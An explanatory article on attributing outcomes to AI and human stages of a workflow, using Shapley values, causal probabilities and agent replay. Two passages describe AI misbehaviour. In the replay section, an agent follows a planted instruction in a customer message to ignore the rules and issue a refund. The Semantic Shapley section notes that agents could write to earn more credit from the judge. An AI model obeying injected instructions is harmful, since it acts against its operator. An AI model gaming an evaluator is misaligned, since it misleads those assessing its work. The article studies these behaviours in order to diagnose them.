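φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of stages in S, and n! is the number of possible orders. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to that coalition. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, as *Compositional RL* (2026) explains in applying the formula to teams of language models. The AI joins first in two orders out of six, directly after the clerk in one, directly after the reviewer in one, and last in two. Its value is therefore

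φ(AI) = 20/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 10/3 = 16.7

and the other two stages follow in the same way:

φ(clerk) = 10/3 + 20/6 + 15/6 + 15/3 = 14.2

φ(reviewer) = 25/3 + 30/6 + 15/6 + 10/3 = 19.2

### Four axioms and a theorem

Averaging is one compromise among many. The insurer could instead scale up the removal effects until they add to 50, which would give the clerk 21.4 and the AI and the reviewer 14.3 each. The argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of these properties, known as its axioms:

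- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole gain: Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the outcome with every stage absent. Textbooks often set v(∅) to zero. *SAVOIR* (2026), which divides the credit for a conversation among its utterances, keeps it in, and so must an insurer whose fallbacks already settle 40 claims correctly.
- **Symmetry.** Two stages that make the same difference to every coalition get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
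- **Null player.** A stage that never changes the outcome gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- **Additivity.** If the outcome is the sum of two parts, each stage's share is the sum of its shares in the parts: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w). An insurer that divides the credit for household and motor claims separately gets the same totals as one that pools them.

Scaled removal effects generally fail additivity. Scaling also fails when two stages duplicate each other completely, because both removal effects are then zero.

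In 1953 Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies the axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, he stated them as three, with efficiency and the null player combined. Under the combined axiom, if a group of stages alone determines the outcome, that group shares all of it and the other stages get nothing. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the more usual version, in which the Shapley value is the only division of the full payoff that satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

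Shapley's proof covered games in which two separate groups always gain at least as much together as they do apart. The insurer's workflow doesn't meet this condition, because the AI and the reviewer gain 20 and 25 alone but only 35 together. Mathematicians later extended the proof to all games, so the result still applies.

### Splitting each interaction equally

Breaking the insurer's 50 claims into interactions shows why there is only one answer. The interaction of all three stages is what remains after subtracting the gains from single stages and the interactions between pairs.

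| Stages | Claims per 100 | Share for each stage involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | +10 | +10 |
| AI | +20 | +20 |
| Reviewer | +25 | +25 |
| Clerk and AI | +10 | +5 |
| Clerk and reviewer | +5 | +2.5 |
| AI and reviewer | −10 | −5 |
| All three | −10 | −3.3 |

The −10 in the last row arises because the AI and the reviewer overlap by 10 claims on raw forms and by 20 after the clerk corrects the file. Presumably a clean file makes the same claims easy for both.

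The +10 that appears only when both the clerk and the AI are working does not depend on the reviewer, so the null player axiom gives the reviewer none of it. The clerk and the AI are interchangeable within this piece, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares 5 each. The same reasoning divides every other row, and by additivity each stage's total is the sum of its shares. The AI gets 20 + 5 − 5 − 3.3 = 16.7, the clerk 10 + 5 + 2.5 − 3.3 = 14.2, and the reviewer 25 + 2.5 − 5 − 3.3 = 19.2. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) summarizes the rule as giving a player full credit for what it wins alone, half for what it wins in a pair, and so on.

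The equal split is open to objection because the axioms behind it are based only on outcomes. A clerk who spends 20 minutes on the phone and an AI that runs for two seconds get equal shares of their joint +10. Staff who think effort or cost should count can agree on unequal weights, but they then give up symmetry and can no longer claim that the mathematics alone determines the split.

### Measuring the eight numbers

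The calculation needs v(S) for all eight coalitions, which correspond to the cells of a factorial design. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes such designs in terms of potential outcomes. With K factors that can each be on or off, there are 2ᴷ combinations, and the researcher randomly assigns cases to each. The method assumes no contamination between arms.

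If the insurer assigns 200 claims to each of its eight versions and the true rates match its table, it will estimate the AI's Shapley value to within about 4.5 points. The margin for the removal effect would be wider, about 6.9 points, because that estimate uses only two of the versions, while the Shapley value uses all 1,600 claims. To reliably rank the AI above the clerk, with Shapley values of 16.7 and 14.2, the insurer would need about 2,600 claims per version, or 21,000 in total.

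The test would also add about 360 wrong settlements over 1,600 claims, because the eight versions get 67.5 claims in 100 right on average, against 90 for the normal workflow. The insurer can avoid paying for these errors if it runs the test on closed files or sends every test claim through the full workflow before paying it.

Statisticians usually summarise a factorial experiment with main effects, which weight the marginal contributions equally instead of by the number of orders. The AI's main effect is (20 + 30 + 10 + 10) ÷ 4 = 17.5. The clerk's is 15 and the reviewer's 20, so the three add up to 52.5, more than the total to be shared. Dubey, Neyman and Weber, in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, observe that efficiency is a natural requirement for fair division but not for describing what it is like to play a given role. An engineer who wants to know how much difference the AI typically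 makes can use 17.5, but an insurer dividing a bonus needs shares that add up to the total.

Sometimes the records cover every combination of readers without an experiment, as in the German screening study. With no reader, the screening programme finds nothing. The software alone finds 102 of the 115 cancers. It adds 23 to those found by a single radiologist and 10 to those found by a pair. Its Shapley value is 102/3 + 23/3 + 10/3 = 45 cancers, and each radiologist gets 35. The software has the largest share, although the programme would find only 10 fewer cancers without it.

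### A colleague or an AI at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 factorial experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, in which staff developed product ideas for their own business units during a one-day workshop. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with one partner from research and one from the commercial side, and with or without an AI tool. The tool ran on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Expert evaluators who did not know the conditions scored each solution from 1 to 10.

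The version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* published in a journal analyses 550 solutions by 791 people. It gives the average quality in each cell, in standard deviations above people working alone without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.373 |
| Two people | 0.245 | 0.392 |

The players here are the AI and the second person. The AI adds 0.373 to one person's result and 0.392 − 0.245 = 0.147 to a pair's, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.260. The second person adds 0.245 without the AI and 0.019 with it, an average of 0.132. The AI gets 66% of the joint gain of 0.392. The separate gains sum to 0.618, so the interaction is 0.392 − 0.618 = −0.226, and adding half of it to each player's separate gain gives the same Shapley values.

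The AI's 66% share is uncertain. The published standard errors put its value of 0.260 between about 0.10 and 0.42. When the researchers controlled for seniority, experience and earlier use of AI, the AI's value barely changed, at 0.263, but the second person's rose to 0.200, so the AI's share fell to 57%. The AI's share also includes the effect of an hour of training in how to use the tool, which only the AI groups received beforehand. Because no group worked without people, the experiment can divide credit only for the improvement over one person working alone, not for the whole solution.

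The division of credit also depends on which outcome is measured. The gains in average quality from the AI and from the colleague overlap heavily. The 2025 version also reports how often people produced solutions that ranked in the top 10%. People working alone without AI did so 5.8% of the time, and pairs with AI were 9.2 percentage points more likely to do so. Individuals with AI showed only a small increase, which could have been chance. For a company that cares mainly about its few best ideas, the colleague and the AI may therefore complement each other.

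### Versions of the workflow that never run

Critics can object that most of the eight versions are hypothetical. No insurer would run a workflow with no clerk and no assessor, but the AI's share depends on the value assigned to that version, v(reviewer) = 65, and on what the insurer assumed would replace the missing roles.

The choice of fallback can greatly change the AI's Shapley value. Suppose the fallback is last year's model instead of an empty stage, and that the old model would settle 55 claims correctly on its own, 75 with the clerk, 72 with the reviewer and 87 with both. The new model adds 5, 5, 3 and 3 claims to these four totals, and its Shapley value falls from 16.7 to 4. The clerk gets 17.5 and the reviewer 13.5. The total to share is 35, because the full workflow settles 90 claims and the old model alone already settles 55.

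Every attribution depends on an alternative, but a removal effect needs only one invented workflow, while the Shapley value for three stages needs seven. Each invented workflow is another chance to make a mistake or manipulate the result. The insurer should therefore write down the fallback for each stage before calculating anything, and prefer fallbacks it could actually use.

The Shapley value can also be calculated using only the combinations that occur. This is useful for internet companies, which run many experiments at the same time and show most users only some of them. *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (2022) treats each experiment as a player and defines a coalition's value as the average result among users who saw that combination of experiments, minus the baseline. For each combination that users experienced, it divides the effect among the active experiments,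 then weights the results.

An insurer could do the same if 70% of its claims went through all three stages and the other 30% were filed online and skipped the clerk. On the full route, the AI's value is 16.7. On the shorter route, the AI adds 20 before the reviewer or 10 after, so its value there is the average, 15. If the two groups of claims are equally difficult, the AI's overall value is 0.7 × 16.7 + 0.3 × 15 = 16.2. The clerk's value falls to 9.9, because the clerk gets no credit for claims filed online.

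### The order of the work

The Shapley value ignores the sequence of steps in a workflow. Half of the six orders it averages over put the reviewer before the AI, although the reviewer's job is to check the AI's work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) makes a related point about AI agents that pass messages to one another. The same agents can produce different results when they send their messages in a different order, so a value attached to the set of agents alone does not fully describe what happened.

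Game theorists have several ways to build structure in. Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and give some orders more weight than others. Precedence constraints are a special case that excludes any order in which a stage joins before one it depends on. Both keep the other three axioms, so the shares still add up to 50:

| Orders allowed | Clerk | AI | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 14.2 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
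| Clerk always first | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer always last | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Working order only | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The Myerson value, another variant, counts cooperation only between players who can communicate. If the clerk's corrections could reach the reviewer only through the AI, the 5 claims that the clerk and the reviewer gain by working together would also depend on the AI, and the AI's share would rise to 18.3.

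These versions answer the objection, but they let whoever picks the constraint decide the split. The vendor will argue that the order of work is the natural one, because it gives the AI 30. The staff can argue for historical order, since the clerks and reviewers were there for years before the insurer bought the AI. That order gives the clerk 10, the reviewer 30 and the AI 10. Neither side is making a mathematical error. Constraints are easiest to defend when they rule out something impossible, for instance when the AI cannot read a form until a clerk has typed it in. An insurer whose AI can read raw forms has no such reason to put the clerk first.

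### A share is not the effect of removal

The AI's Shapley share is 16.7 correct settlements per 100 claims, but dropping the AI would lose only 10. Suppose each correct settlement is worth $100 to the insurer and the AI costs $1,300 per 100 claims. A manager who compared that cost with the AI's share, worth $1,667, might keep the AI, but the insurer would lose only $1,000 by cancelling the contract and would be $300 better off without it.

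Comparing a step's share with its cost can also make a worthwhile step look unprofitable. If the clerk costs $1,450 per 100 claims, the clerk's share of $1,417 is slightly less than the cost. But removing the clerk would lose 15 correct settlements, worth $1,500, so the insurer should keep the clerk.

Under the Shapley value, the second person in a Procter & Gamble pair with AI gets a third of the credit for an average solution. Moving that person to other work would lower quality by 0.019 standard deviations and free a day of their time.

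For one person and one AI, the AI's Shapley value is halfway between what Amin and colleagues call its standalone value and its marginal value. An AI that only repeats what an expert already knows has no marginal value, but it still gets half of its standalone value.

This is reasonable if the aim is to share credit without favouring whoever arrived first. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the measure an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game, which suits someone who does not yet know what the other players will be. *Compositional RL* uses it this way, to measure a model's average usefulness over all the teams it might join. A company choosing one model for dozens of teams may find that average informative. The insurer has one team and knows who is in it, so it still needs the removal effect.

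### Too many combinations

The number of coalitions doubles with each additional stage, so three stages have 8, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Researchers who use Shapley values to explain machine-learning predictions face the same growth, because they treat each model input as a player. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) connects the shortcuts they use to the fractional factorial design, in which an experimenter runs only some of the combinations and so cannot estimate some higher-order interactions.

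The saving is safe only if those interactions are small. If the insurer refuses to run the version with no stages working and assumes that there is no three-way interaction, it would calculate from the other seven numbers that the empty workflow settles 30 claims correctly, when the true figure is 40. It would then divide 60 claims among the stages instead of 50 and credit each stage with 3.3 too many.

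Sampling avoids that assumption. An analyst can draw random orders of the stages, record what each stage adds in each order, and average the results. With twenty stages, 100 random orders require at most about 1,900 versions of the workflow instead of a million. Sampling adds noise to the estimates but does not bias them.

Computer scientists have been looking for ways to make better use of a small number of trials. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a long task, and treat each block of instructions as a player. They calculate the Shapley value by averaging a player's contribution within each coalition size, then averaging across sizes. For the insurer, the AI adds 20 to the empty workflow, an average of 20 when one other stage is present, and 10 when two are. The mean of these is again 16.7. Their method first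 tries the empty set of instructions, the full set, every block alone and every set with one block missing. It then repeatedly picks new combinations that differ by one block from several it has already tried, concentrating on the sizes at which a block's contribution varies most.

On three tasks where they could run every combination, Liu and colleagues found that exact Shapley values distinguished the blocks, while removal effects and solo scores produced many ties. Deleting the highest-ranked blocks clearly lowered performance. They describe their shortcut as a biased approximation meant for ranking blocks, not for measuring each block's contribution exactly. The shortcut also benefits from the fact that the effects of these instructions were mostly additive. *ShaplEIG* (2026) approaches the same problem with Bayesian experimental design, using a statistical model of the results so far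 to pick the next combinations to try.

The approximation that takes the least computation is to remove one player at a time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses it because calculating the exact values for a team of AI agents takes too much computation, and then uses the results as a training reward. The approximation is exact if the players do not interact. In the insurer's workflow, it would give the removal effects again, which leave 15 claims unattributed.

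All of these shortcuts suit software better than people. An engineer can rerun an agent with half of its instructions overnight, but an insurer would have to ask staff to work in dozens of unusual arrangements. A company with twenty stages will usually have to merge them into three or four groups, which also changes the shares. If the two radiologists in the German study count as one player, the software's value rises from 45 cancers to 56, so a vendor has a reason to argue for grouping them.

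### Shapley values from records

An insurer that has only records must estimate the coalition values v(S) from them. If it used the raw percentages in its quarterly records, the Shapley calculation would wrongly credit the AI for receiving the easy claims, even though the result would satisfy all four axioms.

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by defining v(S) as the average outcome if somebody set the factors in S to given values and left the rest to follow naturally. Jung and colleagues call the result the do-Shapley value, after the "do" operator that causal inference researchers use for such an intervention. The more common definition averages the outcome over cases in which those factors happened to have those values. They show that this definition can give credit to a factor that has no effect. For example,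 if the insurer's easy claims all came in through its website, the website could get some of the credit for their high success rate. The do-Shapley value of a causally irrelevant factor is always zero, and they prove that it is the only measure that satisfies this and three similar axioms.

Jung and colleagues also show when the values can be calculated from records alone. Records are enough if, in a diagram of the causes, no factor shares an unrecorded cause with anything it directly affects. A computer can check this condition quickly even when there are too many coalitions to check one by one. The insurer's workflow fails it if clerks hold back disputed claims without recording the dispute. When the condition holds, the researchers offer three estimators, based on weighting, regression and double machine learning. The last is the most robust when the statistical models are partly wrong,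 though they tested all three only in simulations.

No estimator can make up for combinations missing from the data. If every claim last year went through the clerk, the AI and the reviewer, the records cover only one of the eight possible combinations, and the values for the other seven would be guesses.

Another version of the Shapley value helps when performance suddenly changes. Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, divide a single observed change in a system's performance among the inputs that changed, using models of the system's separate parts to predict what would have happened if only some inputs had changed. They applied it to a system that matches advertisements to search queries. Suppose the insurer's correct settlements fall from 90 to 84 in a month when claims became harder and the vendor updated the model. If harder claims alone would have reduced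 them to 86 and the update alone to 89, the separate effects account for five of the six lost settlements, and the sixth comes from the two changes combined. The Shapley value splits the sixth equally, so the harder claims get 4.5 of the lost settlements and the update gets 1.5.

### Reading one transcript instead of rerunning the workflow

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed the Semantic Shapley Value, which uses the written record of a single run and does without the other coalitions. It is intended for teams of AI agents that work by exchanging text. A scoring guide lists the points that a good answer should contain, and a language model traces each point that the final answer did contain back to the earlier statements it came from. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents that could have supplied everything the point needed.

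Suppose the right settlement of an insurance claim depends on the date of the loss, which the clerk corrected, and on the policy limit, which the AI and the reviewer each looked up. The clerk and the AI are then sufficient to reach the right settlement, and so are the clerk and the reviewer. The value of a coalition is 1 if it contains either pair and 0 otherwise, so the ordinary Shapley calculation gives the clerk two-thirds of the credit and the AI and the reviewer one-sixth each.

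The method also drops longer routes to the same answer. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which one agent supplies a key piece of evidence, a second rewrites it, and a third writes the final answer directly from the original. The rewriting only adds a longer route, so the first and third agents each get half the credit and the second gets none.

They tested it on 50 medical questions with a team of three agents, comparing it with exact Shapley values from an exhaustive baseline that scored every combination:

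| Method | Rank agreement with the exhaustive baseline | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive baseline | 1 | 95.9 |
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.814 | 13.7 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Asking a language model to judge the shares directly | 0.479 | 13.7 |

The agreement is a Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The 85.7% reduction in calls follows from the number of agents. Three agents form seven non-empty coalitions, and the method scores only one of them, which cuts calls by six-sevenths. Four agents form fifteen, so the reduction rises to the 93.3% that Jiang and colleagues also report.

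The agreement of 0.814 was measured under favourable conditions. The researchers built the workflow so that each agent solved a separate part of the problem and the parts did not interact, because their proof that the new value equals the ordinary one requires this. They also left out scoring points where the baseline's AI judge contradicted itself across repeated runs. A second experiment used four more complicated workflows, for which no exact answer existed to compare with, so the researchers corrupted the agents one by one with false information and measured how far the score dropped. The drops matched the Semantic Shapley Values well when the corruption was medium or strong (a rank correlation of 0.868) and less well when it was weak (0.612). Some agents that contributed little could still ruin the result when they went wrong, so a small share does not show that a stage is harmless.

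The method depends on a language model to read the transcript and map which statement came from which. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that there is one correct map, but they report that different models drew different maps and arrived at similar shares. The errors they found by hand included misreading points that the scoring guide penalised and missing a second route to the same point, which is the kind of overlap that makes attribution difficult. Agents could also learn how the judge traces ideas and write to earn more credit.

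A human workflow adds a problem that a better judge would not solve. In the insurance claim above, suppose the reviewer sees that the AI has already found the policy limit and approves the file without looking it up. The transcript then contains one source for the limit instead of two, so the clerk and the AI get half the credit each and the reviewer gets none, even though the reviewer would have looked up the limit if the AI had not. Jiang and colleagues rule out such masking in their proof, but it happens in most checking of work that is usually right. On claims that either the AI or the reviewer would get right alone, credit based on a single transcript will tend to go to whoever wrote the answer down first, which in the insurer's workflow is the AI.

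## Whether the AI caused one particular outcome

When the insurer settles a claim wrongly, the customer may want to know whether the AI caused the mistake. The removal effect doesn't show this, because it averages over claims where the AI improves the outcome, worsens it or makes no difference.

### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both occurred. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what we can learn about it from experiments and records. For the insurer, it is the probability that a correct settlement made with the AI would have been wrong without it.

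Let s be the number of claims per 100 that the AI spoils, meaning that the insurer would have settled them correctly without it. The insurer's randomised test supplies the totals in this table, and the other cells depend on s:

| Claims per 100 | Correct without the AI | Wrong without the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the AI | 80 − s | 10 + s | 90 |
| Wrong with the AI | s | 10 − s | 10 |
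| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 10. The AI was necessary for 10 + s of the 90 correct settlements, which is at least 11% of them (10 ÷ 90) and at most 22% (20 ÷ 90). If p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the AI, the general formula is

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

A larger test of the same kind would measure the 90 and the 80 more precisely, but it would not determine s, because each claim would still go through only one arm. Tian and Pearl show that the range is as narrow as such data allow.

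If the AI never spoils a claim, s is 0 and the probability is exactly 11%. Epidemiologists often make the equivalent assumption, that an exposure never protects anybody from the disease it causes. The assumption is doubtful for an AI that advises people. The AI spoils a claim when a reviewer abandons a correct judgement because the AI disagrees, and Riedl and Weidmann's data suggest that people do this.

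Of the 10 claims per 100 that go wrong with the AI, the AI spoiled s, so the probability that it caused the mistake in this customer's settlement is s/10, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A test can therefore show convincingly that an AI halves the number of errors without providing any information about whether it caused a particular one.

In lawsuits over harmful exposures, courts have often asked whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. If it did, the probability of necessity is above 50%, which meets the usual standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl point out that the rule is conservative, because the probability can also exceed 50% when the risk rises by less. The insurer's AI lowers the risk of a wrong settlement from 20% to 10%, so a customer suing under this rule would lose, even though the AI may have caused all of the wrong settlements in that 10%.

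### Narrowing the range

More information about the claims can narrow the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter limits by using the recorded characteristics of each case. Suppose a fifth of the insurer's claims include handwritten documents. On those, the AI lowers the rate of correct settlement from 80% to 70%, and on the rest it raises the rate from 80% to 95%. The overall rates are still 80% and 90%, but the AI must be causing errors on at least 2 claims in 100 that would otherwise have been settled correctly. The lower limit on the probability that the AI caused a correct settlement therefore rises from 11% to 13%. If the claim had no handwritten documents, the range is 16% to 21%.

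Knowing how the workflow operates can also tighten the limits. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of what causes what can do this, because it rules out some possibilities that the data alone leave open. Suppose reviewers open the AI's assessment on 80 of 100 claims and settle 72 of those correctly, along with 18 of the other 20. If an unopened assessment has no effect, those other 20 claims would have turned out the same without the AI, including the 2 settled wrongly. The AI can then have rescued at most 18 of the 90 correctly settled claims instead of 20, so the upper limit falls from 22% to 20%.

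Tian and Pearl also combine experiments with ordinary records, which is useful when staff choose the claims that go to the AI. Suppose that out of 200 claims, staff send the 100 hardest to the AI workflow, which gets 85 right, and handle the rest without the AI, getting 95 right. The test showed that the insurer would settle 80% correctly without the AI, or 160 of the 200. The easier claims account for 95 of those, so without the AI, 65 of the hard claims would have been settled correctly and 35 incorrectly. Therefore, between 20 and 35 of the AI workflow's 85 correct settlements would have been wrong without the AI, or 24% to 41%. The test alone would have given 11% to 22%, which is too low for these claims because staff picked them for their difficulty.

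### Replaying an AI agent

Single cases are easier to investigate when every stage is an AI, because an engineer can run software again, while the insurer can settle a claim only once. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and chooses at each step what to do next, such as looking up an order. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that finds which step caused a bad outcome by rerunning the agent from a given step.

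In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but the mistake was the decision one step earlier. Language models are unreliable at finding the faulty step by reading the transcript. Shah reports that the best such method picked the right step about 14% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark.

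To examine a step, Causal Agent Replay restores everything the agent had available just before that step, including the instructions and all earlier messages. The same model then chooses the step's action again, and the agent continues to the end. The tool repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run's outcome.

Redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it. Suppose the agent would decide to grant the refund 30% of the time. Redrawing either the order lookup or the decision then leads to a refund in 30% of reruns, because the agent makes the decision again in both cases. The harmless lookup therefore appears as important as the bad decision. Redrawing the call to the refund tool leads to a refund every time, because the decision is already in the transcript.

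Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, attributes the outcome to the latest step whose redrawing still changes it by more than chance would explain. Here that step is the decision, since redrawing anything later makes no difference. The result depends on the number of reruns, because with too few, a late step's small but real effect will look like chance.

A rule that attributes a failure to one step cannot handle a failure that happens only when two steps go wrong. Shah tested this on a simulated run that ends badly only if its first two steps both go wrong, and the third step doesn't affect the outcome. Shah's figures imply that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the second step therefore cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and both go wrong only 9% of the time, so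 the effect is 0.91. The two effects add up to 1.61, but even redrawing every step can reduce the failure rate by at most 0.91.

The tool can instead estimate Shapley values by keeping different sets of steps as they were and redrawing the others. The estimates were 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about 0 for the third. They sum to 0.909 before rounding, close to the exact total of 0.91, and the first two are nearly equal, as they should be because those steps matter equally. These tests show that the arithmetic works when the answer is known, but not how well the method does on real failures. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools, because rerunning a real refund would pay the customer twice.

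### Fresh or fixed randomness

Causal Agent Replay uses fresh randomness for every step after the one it redraws. Shah mentions reusing the original run's randomness instead but leaves it for later because it is hard to do. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) compares the two approaches on an invented chain of four steps. The first and third steps are coin flips that affect nothing. The second is a retrieval that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The fourth executes the decision, copying the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reversing it the other 10%. The outcome is the average of the retrieval's result and the execution's result.

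In the run that Mahale examines, both results are 1, so the outcome is 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome when each step is redrawn. In the last column, all later steps keep their original actions, which isolates the step's direct effect.

| Step | Fresh randomness afterwards | Original randomness afterwards | Later actions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin flip | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
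| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second coin flip | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When reruns use fresh randomness, the first coin flip scores the same as the retrieval, because redrawing the coin also redraws the retrieval. Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain, so more reruns cannot separate their scores. When reruns keep the original randomness, the retrieval returns the same result however the coin lands, and both coin flips correctly score zero.

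Holding the randomness fixed can give a step a score of zero even when the step affected the outcome. In about one run in ten, the execution step reverses the retrieval's result, so one of the two results is 1, the other is 0, and the outcome is 0.5. If an engineer redraws the retrieval but keeps the execution step's randomness fixed, the execution step reverses the new result too, and the outcome is always 0.5. The retrieval therefore scores exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25. A step that does nothing also always scores zero under this method, so a zero score can't distinguish the two cases.

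The exact cancellation occurs because the retrieval and the execution count equally towards the outcome. Mahale chose this equal weighting as the worst case and found no exact zeros at the five other weightings tested. A more ordinary problem is a step that always makes the same choice. If the execution always copied the retrieval, redrawing the execution would change nothing, so it would score zero however much the outcome depended on it. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original, since a zero does not measure the step's effect if the action never changed.

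Mahale also ran Shah's rule on 60 runs of the chain. The rule selected the execution step every time, but with randomness held fixed, the retrieval step had the largest effect in 52 runs. Shah's rule finds the last point at which the run could have ended differently, while the fixed-randomness method finds the step whose own action made the most difference. An engineer deciding what to repair would usually want the fixed-randomness result, and someone deciding where to put a final check would want the result from Shah's rule.

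Mahale had no access to a live system, so could not run a planned test of whether companies' logs identify the steps that caused a decision. All of these results come from invented chains, so nobody knows how often the misleading zeros occur in deployed agents.

### The records each estimate needs

A company can replay a decision only if it kept the right records when the agent made it. Mahale lists 12 requirements. The main ones correspond to the estimates as follows:

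| Estimate | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Range for the probability of necessity | Results of a randomised test, ideally with the characteristics of each case |
| Replay with fresh randomness | The order, input and output of every step, what each tool returned, the exact model and software versions, and a fixed rule for scoring the outcome |
| Replay with the original randomness | All of the above, plus a key that regenerates each step's random draw and, ideally, the probabilities the model gave to each possible word |

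The key adds no overhead if engineers build it in from the start, but they cannot add it afterwards. Storing the probabilities adds the most overhead. They matter because the same random number can select a different word once a replay departs from the original text. With the probabilities from both runs, an engineer can match the runs as closely as possible. Without them, an engineer can still replay the run, but the estimates are less precise.

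A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with its randomness setting at zero. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the calculation depends slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. A company replaying a decision should therefore first rerun it unchanged to see how much the output varies, and ignore any effect smaller than that variation.

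The European Union's AI Act will require companies to log what high-risk AI systems do, but these duties do not yet apply. In a regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including AI that assesses creditworthiness, citing delayed standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Most of the rest of the Act already applies, according to the amended *Article 113*.

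*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions and of each decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mahale reads this right as already in force, so a bank that refuses someone a loan on the basis of an AI's score may owe an explanation now, before the Act requires anyone to keep the logs that could support it. The bank might object that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

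Mahale does not claim that the right covers which of an agent's steps caused a decision. The postponed duties would not guarantee an answer either. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. It requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but technical documentation for ten years.

### Why nobody can replay a reviewer

Replay works because engineers can restore everything an agent had available when it acted. Nobody can do this with the insurer's reviewer, who remembers the claim and may have learned how it turned out. If the insurer gives the file to a colleague instead, it learns only what the colleague would have done. Asking the reviewer what they would have done without the AI is also unreliable, since people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work, as the developers in METR's study did.

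The insurer can still repeatedly rerun its AI assessor on the disputed claim. If the assessor nearly always proposes the same settlement, the mistake was not a chance result of one run. If it proposes a different settlement, the insurer still doesn't know how the reviewer would have responded to it.

The insurer can get closer to an answer by planning ahead and having reviewers write down their own decision before they open the AI's assessment. If a reviewer wrote down the right settlement and then changed it to a wrong one after reading the assessment, the AI very probably caused the mistake. However, reviewers may take less care over a first decision they expect to revise, which would make the AI look more necessary than it is.

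### Tracing contributions through a log

Other researchers skip the rerun and work from the record of what the person and the AI did. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes CoTrace, which analyses conversations between a person and an AI. It breaks the goal into small, checkable requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. A language model then identifies who introduced or changed each requirement, and which earlier messages prompted it. A requirement that the user typed can therefore be attributed partly to the AI, for instance if the AI had just asked a question that led to it.

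Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 of people's conversations with older models such as GPT-4o. The models did 96% to 99% of the execution but only 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping. They contributed a larger share of the detailed requirements, including 47% of those in data analysis. In a simulation, vaguer instructions raised the AI's share of requirements from 31% to 70%. A high share can therefore reflect how someone used the AI rather than what the AI can do.

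CoTrace can show people things they missed. Ten participants planned a trip with an AI and rated their contributions before and after seeing its analysis. On average, they lowered the rating of their own part in the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of that change may come from participants anchoring on the scores they saw.

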